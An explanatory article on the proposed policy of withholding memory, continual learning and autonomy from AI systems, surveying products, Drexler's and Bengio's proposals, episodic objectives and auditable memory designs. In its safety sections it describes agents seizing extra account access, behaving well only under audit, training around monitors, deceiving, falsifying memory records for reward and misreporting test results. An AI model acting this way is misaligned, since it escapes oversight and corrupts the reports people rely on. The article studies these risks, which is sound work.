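# Withholding memory, continual learning and autonomy from AI systems as a safety policy

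## Memory, learning and autonomy in AI systems, and what withholding them means

Withholding memory, continual learning and autonomy is a proposed safety policy for capable AI systems. Developers would release systems that forget each conversation when it ends, do not change through use, and do not act for long without a person's approval. Supporters expect such systems to be easier to test and control. Some researchers share their safety concerns but would allow the three properties within limits. Others think the policy's drawbacks are too great, or that it will fail because users and rival companies will add back whatever a developer leaves out. The dispute is mostly about large language models, which produce text, computer code and commands for other software, and the assistants that companies build on them. Memory, learning and autonomy depend on different parts of such an assistant,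 so a company can withhold one and grant another.

### How a model comes to forget

A language model consists largely of its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. *Teaching AI to learn*, an early 2026 article in the AI publication Transformer, describes how these weights are set. They start out random, and training adjusts them little by little. The model first trains on an enormous body of text (pretraining) and then, usually, with methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of sample answers are used to adjust the weights towards the behaviour the developer wants. When training ends, the developer tests the model with standard sets of questions and with red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, and then releases it. After release the model is frozen, which means that nothing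 a user tells it, such as that it did a good job, changes its weights. They stay the same until the developer issues a new version.

Developers have practical reasons for keeping a model's weights frozen. New training tends to overwrite old knowledge, a problem called catastrophic forgetting that researchers have known about for over 35 years. And according to Transformer, if each user's feedback altered the weights, malicious users could easily teach the model racism, while well-meaning ones would gradually erode its original training. So models are currently frozen more because of technical limits than as a policy of restraint.

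A model can read new text without changing its weights. The context window is the text it can take into account at one time, and a session is one continuous interaction held in one such window. When a user sends a second message, the surrounding software adds it to the first message and the model's reply, and the model processes the whole. Within the session, this works like a memory. When the session ends, the model loses access to the text. As Wilf-Townsend (2025) writes in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, nothing carries over into later uses of the tool.

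A frozen model retains nothing from one session to the next, but an AI system built around it can. The system includes one or more models, the interface through which people reach them, and the software that connects the parts. That software can save a note at the end of one session and paste it into the context window at the start of the next, which gives the system memory without changing the model. A system that carries information between sessions is called stateful, and one that doesn't is called stateless, though both may contain the same frozen model. Much of the confusion about whether "AI has memory" comes from mixing up the model and the system.

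### Four levels of learning

In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues sort systems by which part carries experience forward. They distinguish a frozen system from three levels of continual learning (adaptation to experience after release).

| Level | What changes with use | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | No change to last |
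| Learning within a session | The text in the context window | Until the session ends |
| Stored memory | Records outside the weights, which the system can write and read | Across sessions, until someone deletes or rewrites the record |
| Weight learning | The weights themselves, or other parameters of the system | Across sessions, until a further change or a return to an earlier copy |

In their notation, *x* is the input and *z* is the internal state, meaning everything inside the system that experience might alter: earlier messages, saved notes and weights. The system draws each output from a probability distribution, *p*(· | *z*, *x*), which depends on both. After every exchange, an update rule produces a new *z* from the old one, the input, the output and any outside feedback. In a frozen system *z* never changes, so the same input has the same chance of producing each possible output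 for every user on every day. The outputs themselves can still vary because word selection is partly random. If *z* can change, two people who ask the same question may face systems that behave differently, and tests made before release cover only the system's initial state.

Suppose a programmer's company writes dates with the day first. On Monday her coding assistant writes a function that puts the month first, and she corrects it. Later in the same session, she asks for another function that handles dates. On Tuesday she opens a new session and asks for a third.

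If the system is frozen in the strict sense, it handles each request separately, so the correction has no effect. The second function on Monday is as likely to have the month first as if she had never complained. She can get the right format only by repeating the instruction in every request.

If the system learns only within a session, it gets Monday's second function right because her correction is still in the context window. On Tuesday the window is empty, and the system repeats the mistake. In the notation, *z* changes with every message on Monday and is back at its starting value by Tuesday.

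With stored memory, the system writes a record on Monday such as "this user's dates put the day first". On Tuesday the software places that line in the new context window before the user types anything, and the function is right from the start. The model's weights have not changed. The user can read the record, and if she deletes it the old mistake returns, so this kind of learning is fairly easy to inspect and undo.

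With weight learning, the correction changes the numbers inside the model. Tuesday's function is right, but there is no note for her to read or delete. The sure way to reverse the lesson is to restore a copy of the weights from before Monday, which also loses whatever else the model has learned since. The change may also affect more than dates, because an adjustment to the weights can alter behaviour that has no obvious connection with the correction. If all customers share one set of weights, a programmer at another company that puts the month first may start to get her format.

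Pacchiardi and colleagues call a system "frozen" if it does not adapt even from one message to the next, which excludes an ordinary chatbot because it follows a conversation. More commonly, a frozen *model* is one whose weights stay fixed, and such a model can be part of a system at any of the first three levels. Proposals to withhold memory seldom require a system to be frozen in the strict sense. They usually allow learning within a session, since a chatbot without it could not answer a follow-up question, and restrict what the system keeps afterward.

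Systems can also combine levels, and at the higher two, a store of notes or a set of weights may belong to one user or to a whole company. Pacchiardi and colleagues do not count fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) that a user deliberately starts, or new versions from the developer, as continual learning, though both look similar from outside. Both are single, deliberate acts, whereas continual learning goes on by itself as people use the system. The distinction is sensible, although one company's products are now very close to the boundary.

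### Autonomy as a separate property

Autonomy is the extent to which a system chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. It is separate from what the system retains. It depends on what the system can access (files, a web browser, a payment account), which of its actions need a person's approval, and how long it runs between checks.

Memory and autonomy are separate properties of an AI system, so withholding one may do little about the risks of the other. An AI language tutor that keeps a record of a student's weak verbs over two years, but answers only when the student writes, has memory and no autonomy. It could record a mistake about the student and keep it for months, and a rule that a person must approve each action does little to prevent this. A coding agent told to "make the failing tests pass" has autonomy and no memory if it works unsupervised through the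 night in a single session, opening files, running commands and rewriting code, and then begins the next job with an empty context window. It could delete the wrong folder within an hour, and a policy against lasting memory does little to prevent that.

Memory and autonomy are harder to separate in practice than their definitions suggest. Pacchiardi and colleagues count agents with file editors among the systems with stored memory, because an agent can later read the files it writes. The overnight agent stays memoryless only if someone deletes the files it leaves or keeps later sessions from reading them. Granting autonomy over a computer's files therefore tends to grant some memory too, even unintentionally. Adding memory does not add autonomy in the same way, since the tutor's records give it no new power to act.

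### What products do now

Stored memory is now common. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a company announcement from June 2026, traces its growth in ChatGPT. In April 2024 the assistant began to save short notes during a conversation, mostly when a user asked it to remember something. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which goes through past chats and composes memories without being asked. The June 2026 version also updates old entries as time passes, for example by changing a planned trip to Singapore into a past one. Users can read a summary of what the system has stored and correct it. Kosmo's *Neue Memory-Funktion*, an Austrian report, says the new version went first to paying subscribers in the United States and then to more countries and plans. It also gives OpenAI's own figure of about 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users at the end of September 2026, though not all of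 them have memory switched on.

Claude, Anthropic's assistant, also keeps information from chats in a separate database that it can consult, as Transformer describes, while its weights stay frozen. *When AI remembers everything*, an article by Brodsky for IBM, names Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies pursuing similar features.

ChatGPT's settings show that withholding memory can be partial. According to Kosmo, one kind of temporary chat can use existing memories but creates no new ones, while another does neither. A user's correction might also outlast the conversation through model training. Exame's *Como ver o que o ChatGPT lembra sobre você* (2026) notes that a separate setting controls whether OpenAI may use a person's chats to improve its models, and that turning off one setting does not change the other. If a user turns off only memory, the assistant will not remember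 their earlier chats, but those chats may still contribute to the next model.

Companies that train on users' conversations normally release the resulting model some months later. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has cut that delay to hours for Tab, a model that predicts the programmer's next edit and suggests it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the company trains Tab, which handles more than 400 million requests a day, on which suggestions users accept and reject. In a simplified version of the scheme, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), which equals *p* − 0.25. Training for higher reward therefore teaches the model to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above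 25%. The method needs fresh data from the current model, so Cursor releases a new version, collects users' responses and trains again every one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Cursor has since applied the method from Tab, which does one narrow job, to Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. In each cycle, Cursor turns billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from user interactions into reward signals, adjusts all the model's weights, runs a set of tests on the new version and releases it if nothing has got notably worse. The measured gains were modest. In a comparison on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the code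 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

Composer fits the definition of weight learning because its weights change after release in response to use. But the company pools the data, tests every version and decides whether to release it, so one could equally call Composer a frozen model with an extremely short release cycle. The programmer who corrected the dates would notice the difference, because her correction on Monday would be a tiny part of an enormous batch. On Tuesday, Composer might be slightly better for everyone without having learned her employer's date format.

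No general-purpose model that updates its weights from each user's experience seems to have reached the market by late November 2026. Wilf-Townsend wrote in December 2025 that no laboratory had released one. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, had predicted that 2026 would bring a satisfying solution to continual learning. Google researchers had published designs in which part of a model updates itself during use, but their demonstration model, HOPE, had at most 1.3 billion weights, while a leading commercial model of the time had an estimated trillion. In November 2026 Noeri, a new company with $110 million in funding, still described current models as frozen after training, though it has a commercial reason to stress the problem because it sells a product meant to fix it. That product proposes changes to a customer's instructions and tools, and sometimes to the weights, and sends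 each change to a person for approval.

Research has gone further than products. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Liu et al., 2026) reports that an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and alter, improved itself by editing its own weights without the usual training procedure. The model had 27 billion weights and received graded answers to practice problems in mathematics. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). The newspaper's reading of the full paper is that the gains did not build up over eight consecutive sessions, because each session started from the original weights and five ended with the model withdrawing its edit. The abstract describes accuracy as only rising over those sessions, which could suggest that the model kept learning. The newspaper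 had found no independent replication by 26 November.

Autonomy has reached consumers faster. ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) lists three always-on assistants on sale in November 2026: OpenAI's dots, Meta's Muse and Grok Bot. Muse does tasks such as booking tickets and checking a user's subscriptions. A dot can work on several of its owner's computers, testing an app on one while the owner writes code on another.

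Under the policy, companies would mostly continue not to sell weight learning, which nobody yet sells in general form. But they would have to remove stored memory, which people already use, and restrict the autonomous products they are now expanding.

### Who can withhold

The designer, the company that trains the model, has the most say over weight learning. If it keeps the weights on its own computers, nobody else can change them except through services it chooses to offer. Google, for example, lets business customers add small trainable layers to its Gemini models. If it publishes the weights, whoever downloads them can decide what further training to do. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor's Composer 2 and 2.5 start from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. Cursor largely decided what the model learned after that.

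A company that deploys someone else's model controls the software around it. It decides whether the model can store notes, which tools it can use and which actions need a person's consent. A hospital could buy access to a full-featured model and give its staff a version that forgets each session and can only produce text. It could not change a closed model's weights so that it learns, or stop the designer from replacing the model with a new version. Many firms, including OpenAI, are both designer and deployer, which makes the distinction easy to miss. Users also have some control. They can switch memory off and on, or add outside software that supplies what the company left out.

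Wilf-Townsend observes that parts of the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 determine which models they cover by the computing power used in training, a less informative measure for a model that keeps learning afterwards. He also describes how responsibility could become unclear. A developer trains a model that does not discriminate, a software firm adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent's daily use gradually teaches it to discriminate, without anyone intending it. The agent caused the change but is the person least able to detect it. One response he considers is for regulators to govern how developers let their models change, which would make withholding a duty rather than a company's choice. Such a duty could also bind companies that would rather not withhold, which no single designer or deployer can do.

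## The case for building bounded services and predictors instead of lasting agents

People who would withhold memory, learning and autonomy from AI systems usually still want capable AI. They think that systems which stop after one task or one answer could provide most of what people want from AI. If so, a lasting agent adds danger but little benefit. Eric Drexler has developed this idea for a wide range of separate services, and Yoshua Bengio for a single predictor without goals. Other researchers have added arguments about incentives, testing and the stability of a system's values. No argument covers all three properties, and some of the best-known ones have little to do with memory.

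### Services that do not learn on the job

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) distinguishes two senses of the word "intelligent". People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well. Because the two go together in humans, people can wrongly assume that a very capable machine must also keep learning. Drexler gives the example of an expert who can no longer form long-term memories because of a drug or a neurological defect. She might still solve hard problems brilliantly, and people would still call her intelligent. Software routinely separates performance from learning, as every frozen model does.

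The learning then has to happen elsewhere. In Drexler's scheme, developers collect experience from many copies of a system, train an improved version centrally, test it and send it out. His example is self-driving cars. If *N* cars report to one centre, they gather a given amount of driving experience in 1/*N* of the time a single car would need, and each car's share of the training cost falls in the same proportion. A thousand cars collect in one day what one car would collect in almost three years. Supervision also takes less human effort, because when an unfamiliar situation calls for advice, a person can advise the whole fleet at once instead of each car separately.

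A translation service performs a bounded task in Drexler's sense. It can draw on enormous knowledge, but it has nothing left to pursue once the translation is done. For broader needs, he imagines services that design, test and criticise new services. Together they would have general abilities, and no single service would have to be an all-purpose agent. He writes that continuous existence, self-modification and the pursuit of goals in the world are necessary for organisms but optional for AI systems. Fixed systems also cannot negotiate, because they cannot adapt to each other, so a developer can have one criticise another's plans with less fear that they will collude.

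Drexler's argument is strongest against letting individual copies update their own weights. He recommends learning from pooled use, and Cursor's Composer comes fairly close to what he described, although its five-hour cycle leaves little time for testing. His case against memory is weaker, because he shows that capable systems can do without it but not that it is dangerous. On autonomy, he opposes general agents with open-ended goals but accepts agents that do bounded tasks.

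Drexler also claims that general agents offer "no compelling value" beyond what services could provide, which the AI researcher Richard Ngo disputes. If Drexler is right, developers would give up little by not building such agents. In 2023 he thought that language models had made the separation between learning and action even clearer, and he called persistent memory strictly optional. But he conceded that a single model now had a range of skills that he had expected to require many specialised components. He also conceded that general agents looked easier to build than before, and thought people would probably build them. In 2019 he had already warned that someone could assemble services into an agent, such as one that maximises money, and that there is no sharp boundary between agents and other systems.

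### A predictor with no goals of its own

Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, founded the non-profit LawZero to develop a system he calls Scientist AI. Bengio's *Introducing LawZero* describes it as non-agentic and "memoryless and state-less". It would take a question, such as how likely a particular order of chemicals is to lead to an injury, and return a probability, such as 2%. Answering the question would not change the system.

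*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio's group, describes three pillars of agency, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge, affordances are the actions open to a system, and goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another when all else is equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it favours winning over losing. A program trained only to classify data accurately is not, although it would acquire a preference if its designers gave one class twice the weight of another. The paper claims that the worst dangers require all three pillars, so removing any one would prevent most ways of losing control. LawZero summarises the group's plan as limiting affordances and goal-directedness while pursuing intelligence.

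Memory matters to the argument because pursuing a goal requires a persistent state. The facts alone don't determine which outcome to prefer, so a goal is an arbitrary choice, and a system needs a lasting record of that choice to pursue it. But a system without memory can still have goals, because a frozen model's weights are also a persistent state. If training has left a goal in them, that goal is present in every session, even if the model's notes are deleted between sessions. Whether a memoryless predictor is free of goals therefore depends mostly on how its developers trained it.

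Bengio's later work focuses on that training. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough under stated conditions. The safety case has two main requirements.

The first requirement is to change the training data, which ordinarily mixes facts with things that people believe, want or pretend. LawZero would rewrite most of it as records of someone saying something. For example, a claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward would become a record that the Flat Earth Society stated this in 2025. The predictor has to explain why someone made the statement, and it treats the claim itself as a hypothesis with its own probability. It can learn a great deal about human motives this way without imitating them.

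The second requirement, consequence-invariance, forbids any training signal that depends on what happens after people use the predictor's answers. Developers also may not choose between two saved versions by comparing how each performed after release. They can record such results, but only as data for a later training run.

Much current practice breaks this rule, including Cursor's training of Tab and training on human feedback generally. Both methods adjust a model based on how its output affects a person, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a source of goals nobody specified. Their argument therefore counts against updating a model's weights from live use, including the pooled learning that Drexler recommends.

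The mathematical result at the centre of the case bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

*P*(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

If all possible predictors are sorted into bands by how well they meet the training objective, some share of each band is dangerous before training starts. *R* is the largest of these shares, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a band. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has measured either quantity for a real system.

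Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Suppose the predictor screens another AI system's actions, and thirty of those actions together make up a cyberattack. To let the attack through, the predictor must underestimate the danger thirty times while remaining accurate elsewhere. If the underestimates were independent and each had a probability of one in ten, the probability of all thirty would be 10⁻³⁰. But errors in a trained network are seldom independent. A single blind spot about one type of software could produce all thirty, so the strength of the argument depends on how rare such shared errors are. Their argument about *C* is that training contains no signal about which predictors would cause harm, so it does not directly favour harmful ones.

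The most developed argument for memoryless AI, from Bengio and colleagues, depends very little on the AI's lack of memory. They call statelessness "a further mitigation" against strategies that would need to carry something from one question to the next.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the safety case as a formal one that rests on assumptions and gives no absolute guarantee. The case does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or the safety of larger agentic systems built on the predictor. The paper also specifies what rewriting the training data must achieve but gives no finished method for doing it.

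### How much agency Scientist AI allows

In an interview recorded on 16 April 2026, the podcast host Rob Wiblin suggested that Scientist AI was more compatible with agency than people had realized. Bengio agreed and said the misunderstanding was partly due to how he had presented the idea. He had stressed predictors without hidden goals, while companies and their customers wanted agents.

Bengio now describes two stages. First, the predictor would serve as a guardrail for agents that other companies build. An agent proposes an action, the predictor estimates the probability of harm, and ordinary software blocks the action if the estimate is too high. Later, LawZero would build an agent from the predictor itself. For each possible action, the software would use the predictor to estimate the probability that it would both achieve the user's goal and meet a safety goal, and would choose on that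 basis. Bengio believes that similar mathematics can apply to this agent, but the July safety case covers only the predictor. His proposal would keep autonomy but move it into code that people can inspect.

Someone less careful could turn the predictor into an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes how a user might repeatedly ask what an agent would do to reach some goal, carry out each answer through a scaffold (ordinary software around the model) and feed the results back in. The paper proposes using the predictor to screen questions and answers too, and blocking those that seem too risky. This helps only while whoever runs the system leaves the screen in place.

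*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an informal reply, raises the related worry that a predictor with no goals, if asked how to cure cancer, might still produce a plan whose third step is to build an agent that cures cancer. The screen could catch this step if the predictor rated it as dangerous, but otherwise people might follow the plan.

The same critic doubts that a system can do science without acting. When two things occur together, either may cause the other or both may share a cause, and scientists often find out which by intervening. One commenter answered that some assumptions are easy to supply, such as that causes generally precede effects and that people are usually right when they describe causes. The critic replied that this would produce a well-organised index of human knowledge, not a scientist. The objection seems too strong, because a predictor can learn from experiments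 that people have already run if the results are in its training data. But someone still has to choose and carry out new experiments, and a system that did so itself would probably learn faster.

Speed matters because of the competition. According to the introduction to Wiblin's interview, some critics fear that Scientist AI will arrive too late to make a difference. LawZero had raised about $35 million by the time of the interview, but a predictor on the scale of the leading models would cost billions.

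### Limits on control and on planning ahead

The most direct argument against autonomy comes from Margaret Mitchell and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the risks to people grow with the amount of control they hand over to a system. An agent that misreads an instruction can do more damage when nobody has to approve its next step, even if it has no hidden goals. Mitchell and colleagues would still allow agents with partial autonomy, where people keep some control. Their argument applies equally to agents with and without long-term memory.

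A more technical approach leaves a system free to act and limits how far ahead its training rewards it for planning. In reinforcement learning, a system receives a numerical reward for what it does, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. An episode is a bounded stretch of activity, such as one night's work. If a system earns rewards *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on up to *r*ₜ during the episode, an episodic objective is simply their sum:

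*G* = *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₜ

A lasting objective also adds the totals of later episodes, usually with a discount that makes distant rewards count for less. With a discount of 0.9 per episode, it is:

*G*₁ + 0.9*G*₂ + 0.9²*G*₃ + …

A coding agent that earns one point for every test its code passes overnight could use part of tonight to create an extra user account with wide permissions, losing one point tonight but gaining five tomorrow. The action is worth −1 under the episodic objective, because tomorrow doesn't count, so training discourages it. It is worth −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5 under the lasting objective, so training encourages it. A steeper discount would not help much, since the action has a positive value whenever the discount factor is above 0.2. If the account kept earning five extra points every night, the action's value would rise to −1 + 45 = 44. Resources and access tend to keep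 producing reward in this way, which is why researchers expect agents with lasting objectives to accumulate them.

The same arithmetic discourages useful preparation. Writing clear documentation would also lose the agent one point tonight and gain it five tomorrow, so the work would again score −1 under the episodic objective. A developer would have to reward documentation separately. The protection also covers only payoffs that arrive after the episode ends. If the account lost the agent one point at midnight and gained it five by dawn, within the same episode, it would be worth 4 even to the episodic agent. An episode that lasts six months gives very little protection, so the argument also supports a limit on how long an agent runs.

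An agent with a short-term objective could still gain from influencing the outside world if the effects reached it before the episode ended, for example by persuading someone to interfere with its reward. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter addressed this by putting the agent's human operator in a sealed room with the computer and ending the episode when the door opens. Events outside could then no longer change the rewards the agent was trying to maximise. They proved that, under their assumptions, such an agent would eventually have no incentive to seek power in the outside world.

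The boxed agent learns from one episode to the next, but its objective ends with each episode, and the box restricts its actions. The design is therefore an argument against lasting goals and unconfined autonomy, but it permits memory and learning. The proof applies to an idealised agent that maximises its episodic reward. It would take experiments to find out whether a language model trained on short tasks ends up planning only within those tasks.

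### Tests that stay valid

The simplest argument for freezing a model is that the tests then apply to what people use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) makes this argument with the case of a government institute that tests a model and writes a report before the developer releases it. If the weights stay fixed, the report describes the released model until the next version, but if they change with use, it gradually goes out of date.

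The article describes an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, that refuses to write malware in testing. After release, users sometimes object to a refusal and say they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. If CodeBot learns from whatever satisfies users, it learns that people who object should usually be helped. Over thousands of conversations it refuses less and less, although nobody has attacked it. It may also learn about software vulnerabilities from legitimate researchers, which would make the original assessment of its abilities outdated too. Learning alters the same weights that produce refusals, and nothing protects them.

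If a model learns from every interaction, it also learns from repeated testing. It might become more careful when questions look like a test and stay careless elsewhere. Freezing the model avoids this, provided that developers say when they replace it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that companies reveal little about how often they replace models.

The article explicitly exempts stored memory because a harmful record, unlike a harmful pattern in the weights, is easy to delete. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, from a 2026 series on the forum LessWrong, is more cautious about stored memory. Testers can put a new system through thousands of situations, but they can't easily reproduce the notes it will build up over several months of work, with each entry leading to the next. Notes invented for a test may not affect the system in the same way.

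Both positions are reasonable, because one concerns the model and the other the system around it. Stored memory doesn't change the model that the testers examined, but it may change how the system behaves. A company that finds a problem can still switch off the memory and return to the system that was tested.

Freezing a model after release also protects other safeguards. Developers sometimes remove dangerous material, such as details of how to make a weapon, from the text a model trains on. A frozen model can take in only a limited amount of that material within a session. A system that kept learning could acquire it piece by piece from a patient user, and each piece might look harmless to a filter. Continued learning can also weaken a second model's monitoring of an agent. If the agent learns from the monitor's scores, it is in effect training to get past the monitor.

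### Three ways values could change after release

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes three ways a system's values (the aims and priorities that show in its behaviour) might change. If those values stayed the same, letting tests go out of date might do no great harm.

The first route is uncontrolled generalisation, in which a system draws broader lessons from its experience than anyone intended. A developer can remove training tasks that reward bad conduct before release, but afterwards the tasks come from customers. The post compares this with how billing by the hour may make someone less honest about time, and working in sales may make someone more manipulative. It cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2026), who trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs that an AI had written it. Such an agent might learn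 a narrow trick, or it might learn that concealment is acceptable in general, and researchers can't yet reliably predict which. This is mainly an argument against weight learning, since lessons stored as text are easier to notice and limit.

The second route is reflection whose conclusions persist. Suppose an assistant has instructions to be both helpful and honest, and a grieving user begs it for false reassurance. The assistant reasons its way to a general rule that kindness outranks honesty. The rule disappears if the assistant forgets the session, but if it saves the rule, the next day's reasoning starts from there. Over many sessions, its separate commitments could shrink to one simple principle with consequences that nobody would have approved. Ngo calls this process value systematisation. His example is the utilitarian, who starts from ordinary moral intuitions and ends up caring mainly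 about total welfare.

Stored memory is enough for this to happen, so this is the strongest argument against memory here. It is also speculative. An agent might think carefully about how to reach a goal without ever questioning the goal, and the post acknowledges that several researchers disagree with its expectations. Some reflection may also be desirable. Anthropic's constitution for Claude encourages the model to examine its values, in the hope that values that survive this will be more robust.

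In the third route, conclusions or values spread between copies of an AI system. Several copies of Anthropic's coding agent can already work from one shared file of instructions. If thousands of copies shared a memory, an unusual conclusion reached by one could reach all the others. Alex Mallen, whose argument the post takes up, thinks that some values would spread more readily than others. A copy whose values favour long-term influence has a reason to write them into the shared memory, and most others do not. If ten thousand copies used the same memory and one in a thousand did this, all ten thousand would read entries written by ten copies.

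This route depends more on memory being shared than on memory itself. If each user had a separate store, entries would stay with the user whose sessions produced them. Shared weights would spread a change as widely as a shared store, and the change would be harder to see. However, if memory is stored as text, an agent with access to its files could copy everything it had learned to another computer without having to steal the model's weights.

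None of the three routes requires much autonomy, although an agent that works alone for weeks has more chances to form and record new conclusions. All three become more serious when changes are hard to read and unbounded. The post generally favours learning through text and expresses the hope that companies will not release agents with unbounded updates to the public. That is a much narrower restriction than withholding memory altogether, as in the system Bengio described when he launched LawZero.

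## The case for allowing memory and learning within limits

Some researchers share many of these worries but would withhold less. They think an assistant can have memory if people can read, correct and delete it, and can learn if it stays close to the version that testers examined. They would rule out only changes that nobody can read, limit or undo. Most memory features in current products would meet that standard or come close, but updating a model's weights without supervision would not.

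### DeChant's risks and rules

*Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) discusses episodic memory, which is memory of events one took part in, such as a trip to Paris. Language models already have plenty of another kind of memory, knowledge of facts such as that Paris is the capital of France. DeChant expects episodic memory to make agents better at planning and solving problems, and therefore harder to understand and control.

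DeChant describes four risks, beginning with deception. Any agent can deny having done something, but to keep up a complicated lie for weeks it must remember what it did and what it told people. He cites an experiment in which researchers pressured GPT-4 to do something illegal in a simulation. GPT-4 deceived strategically about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. This is weak evidence about lasting memory, since a scratchpad mainly gives a model space to reason.

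Memory could also improve an agent's situational awareness. The agent might notice that safety audits come at regular times, or contain a certain type of question, and behave well only during audits. Another risk is that an agent remembers things its user would rather it forgot. One member of a household could use a robot's memories to spy on the others, and a company or government might want the same records.

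The remaining risk is that nobody can know before release what an agent will experience or how it will use the memory. DeChant imagines a household robot that sees its owner borrow sugar from the flat next door. When the owner later asks for cookies, the robot tries to get sugar the same way, without understanding that the owner needed the neighbour's permission to go in. He adds that several hundred examples in a prompt can override a model's safety training, and that a collection of recalled memories might do this by accident.

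DeChant doesn't conclude that agents should go without memory. He proposes four principles:

- People can read the memories, either directly or through accurate summaries and answers to questions.
- Users can add and delete memories.
- The memories are in a format that people can isolate and detach from the rest of the system.
- The agent cannot edit its memories.

People can reliably delete an AI system's memories only if the memories are kept in a store that can be detached from the model, since a memory spread through the weights might survive an attempt to delete it. A detachable store also lets the people who control it withhold an agent's past from the agent. Almost any other information is hard to withhold, since an agent with internet access can look it up, even if its developers removed it from the training data.

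The ban on agents editing their own memories protects the accuracy of the record. Suppose a cleaning robot's reward depends on how many rooms its memory shows it has cleaned. It could earn more by adding rooms to the record than by cleaning them. DeChant admits that this ban is in some tension with letting users edit freely, since a memory store that is easy for people to change may also be easy for the agent to change.

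### When the model writes its own notes

Current products break the rule against editing. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a guide for developers, describes a folder of files that lasts between sessions. Claude can create, rewrite, rename and delete these files, and is instructed to record its progress in them and keep the folder organised. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users write one set of files, containing standing instructions, and Claude writes another, called auto memory, to save things such as debugging insights and the user's preferences. Auto memory is on by default, but users can switch it off.

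Letting the model revise its notes helps keep limited space free for useful ones. Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of auto memory when a session starts. If Claude could add notes but never change them, outdated entries would soon take up space needed for useful ones.

Developers could keep a weaker form of the rule. Claude only requests changes through the memory tool, and the developer's application makes them. The application could save a copy of each file before overwriting it, and keep the copies where Claude can't reach them. Claude could then tidy its working notes without destroying the evidence of what they used to contain.

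But keeping every version makes deletion harder. RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results*, part of a security guide, recommends disabling, encrypting or purging stored memory that is no longer needed, partly to avoid exposing private data. A sensible compromise would be to let people, but not the agent, erase old versions.

A protected note can also be wrong from the start. If an agent writes "all tests passed" when two failed, preventing edits only preserves the error. People need a separate record of what the agent did, made by software that the agent doesn't control.

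### Springdrift's case for auditable memory

*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes software that runs an agent continuously over weeks or months and keeps such a record. Brady argues that long-lived agents should be built for auditing from the beginning, because adding memory to a stateless tool gives it "recall without accountability".

Springdrift's memory is append-only, so in normal operation the software adds entries but never changes or deletes them. It works out the current state by replaying the entries in order, and if the agent corrects a fact, the log keeps both versions. The system's confidence in a fact halves every 30 days, but the fact stays in the log. A separate log covers every language model call, tool use and safety decision. Brady uses it to reconstruct 56 seconds of the agent's work on 28 March, which included six model calls and five tool calls.

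The trial involved one agent and one human operator over 23 days. On 21 March the agent noticed odd patterns in its conversations and traced them to a real security flaw, which let its subordinate agents send it messages that appeared to come from the operator. A safer design replaced the faulty tool. Brady chose this episode and four others as illustrations, and didn't test which parts of the system made them possible.

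His argument for auditing is convincing, but auditing doesn't require the agent to have memory. An operator can log everything a stateless system does without letting the system read the log. Memory lets the agent compare events across days, which seems to have helped it find the flaw. The same ability would help an agent spot the pattern in its safety audits, as DeChant fears.

Readable memory does little to limit autonomy. Anthropic warns that Claude treats its memory files as context and may not follow them, so a user who wants to be sure an action is blocked needs a separate software rule. Springdrift has such rules. Its agent can send email only to addresses on a fixed list, whatever its memory contains, and work started by a schedule or an incoming email gets stricter checks than work the operator requests directly.

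### Bounded and legible updates

DeChant's principles concern memory. Subramani and Arike's series *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* offers a more general way to separate acceptable from unacceptable learning. One post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, calls updates unbounded if the agent can drift arbitrarily far from the version developers tested. Updates are legible if people can read what the agent has learned, and opaque if they can't.

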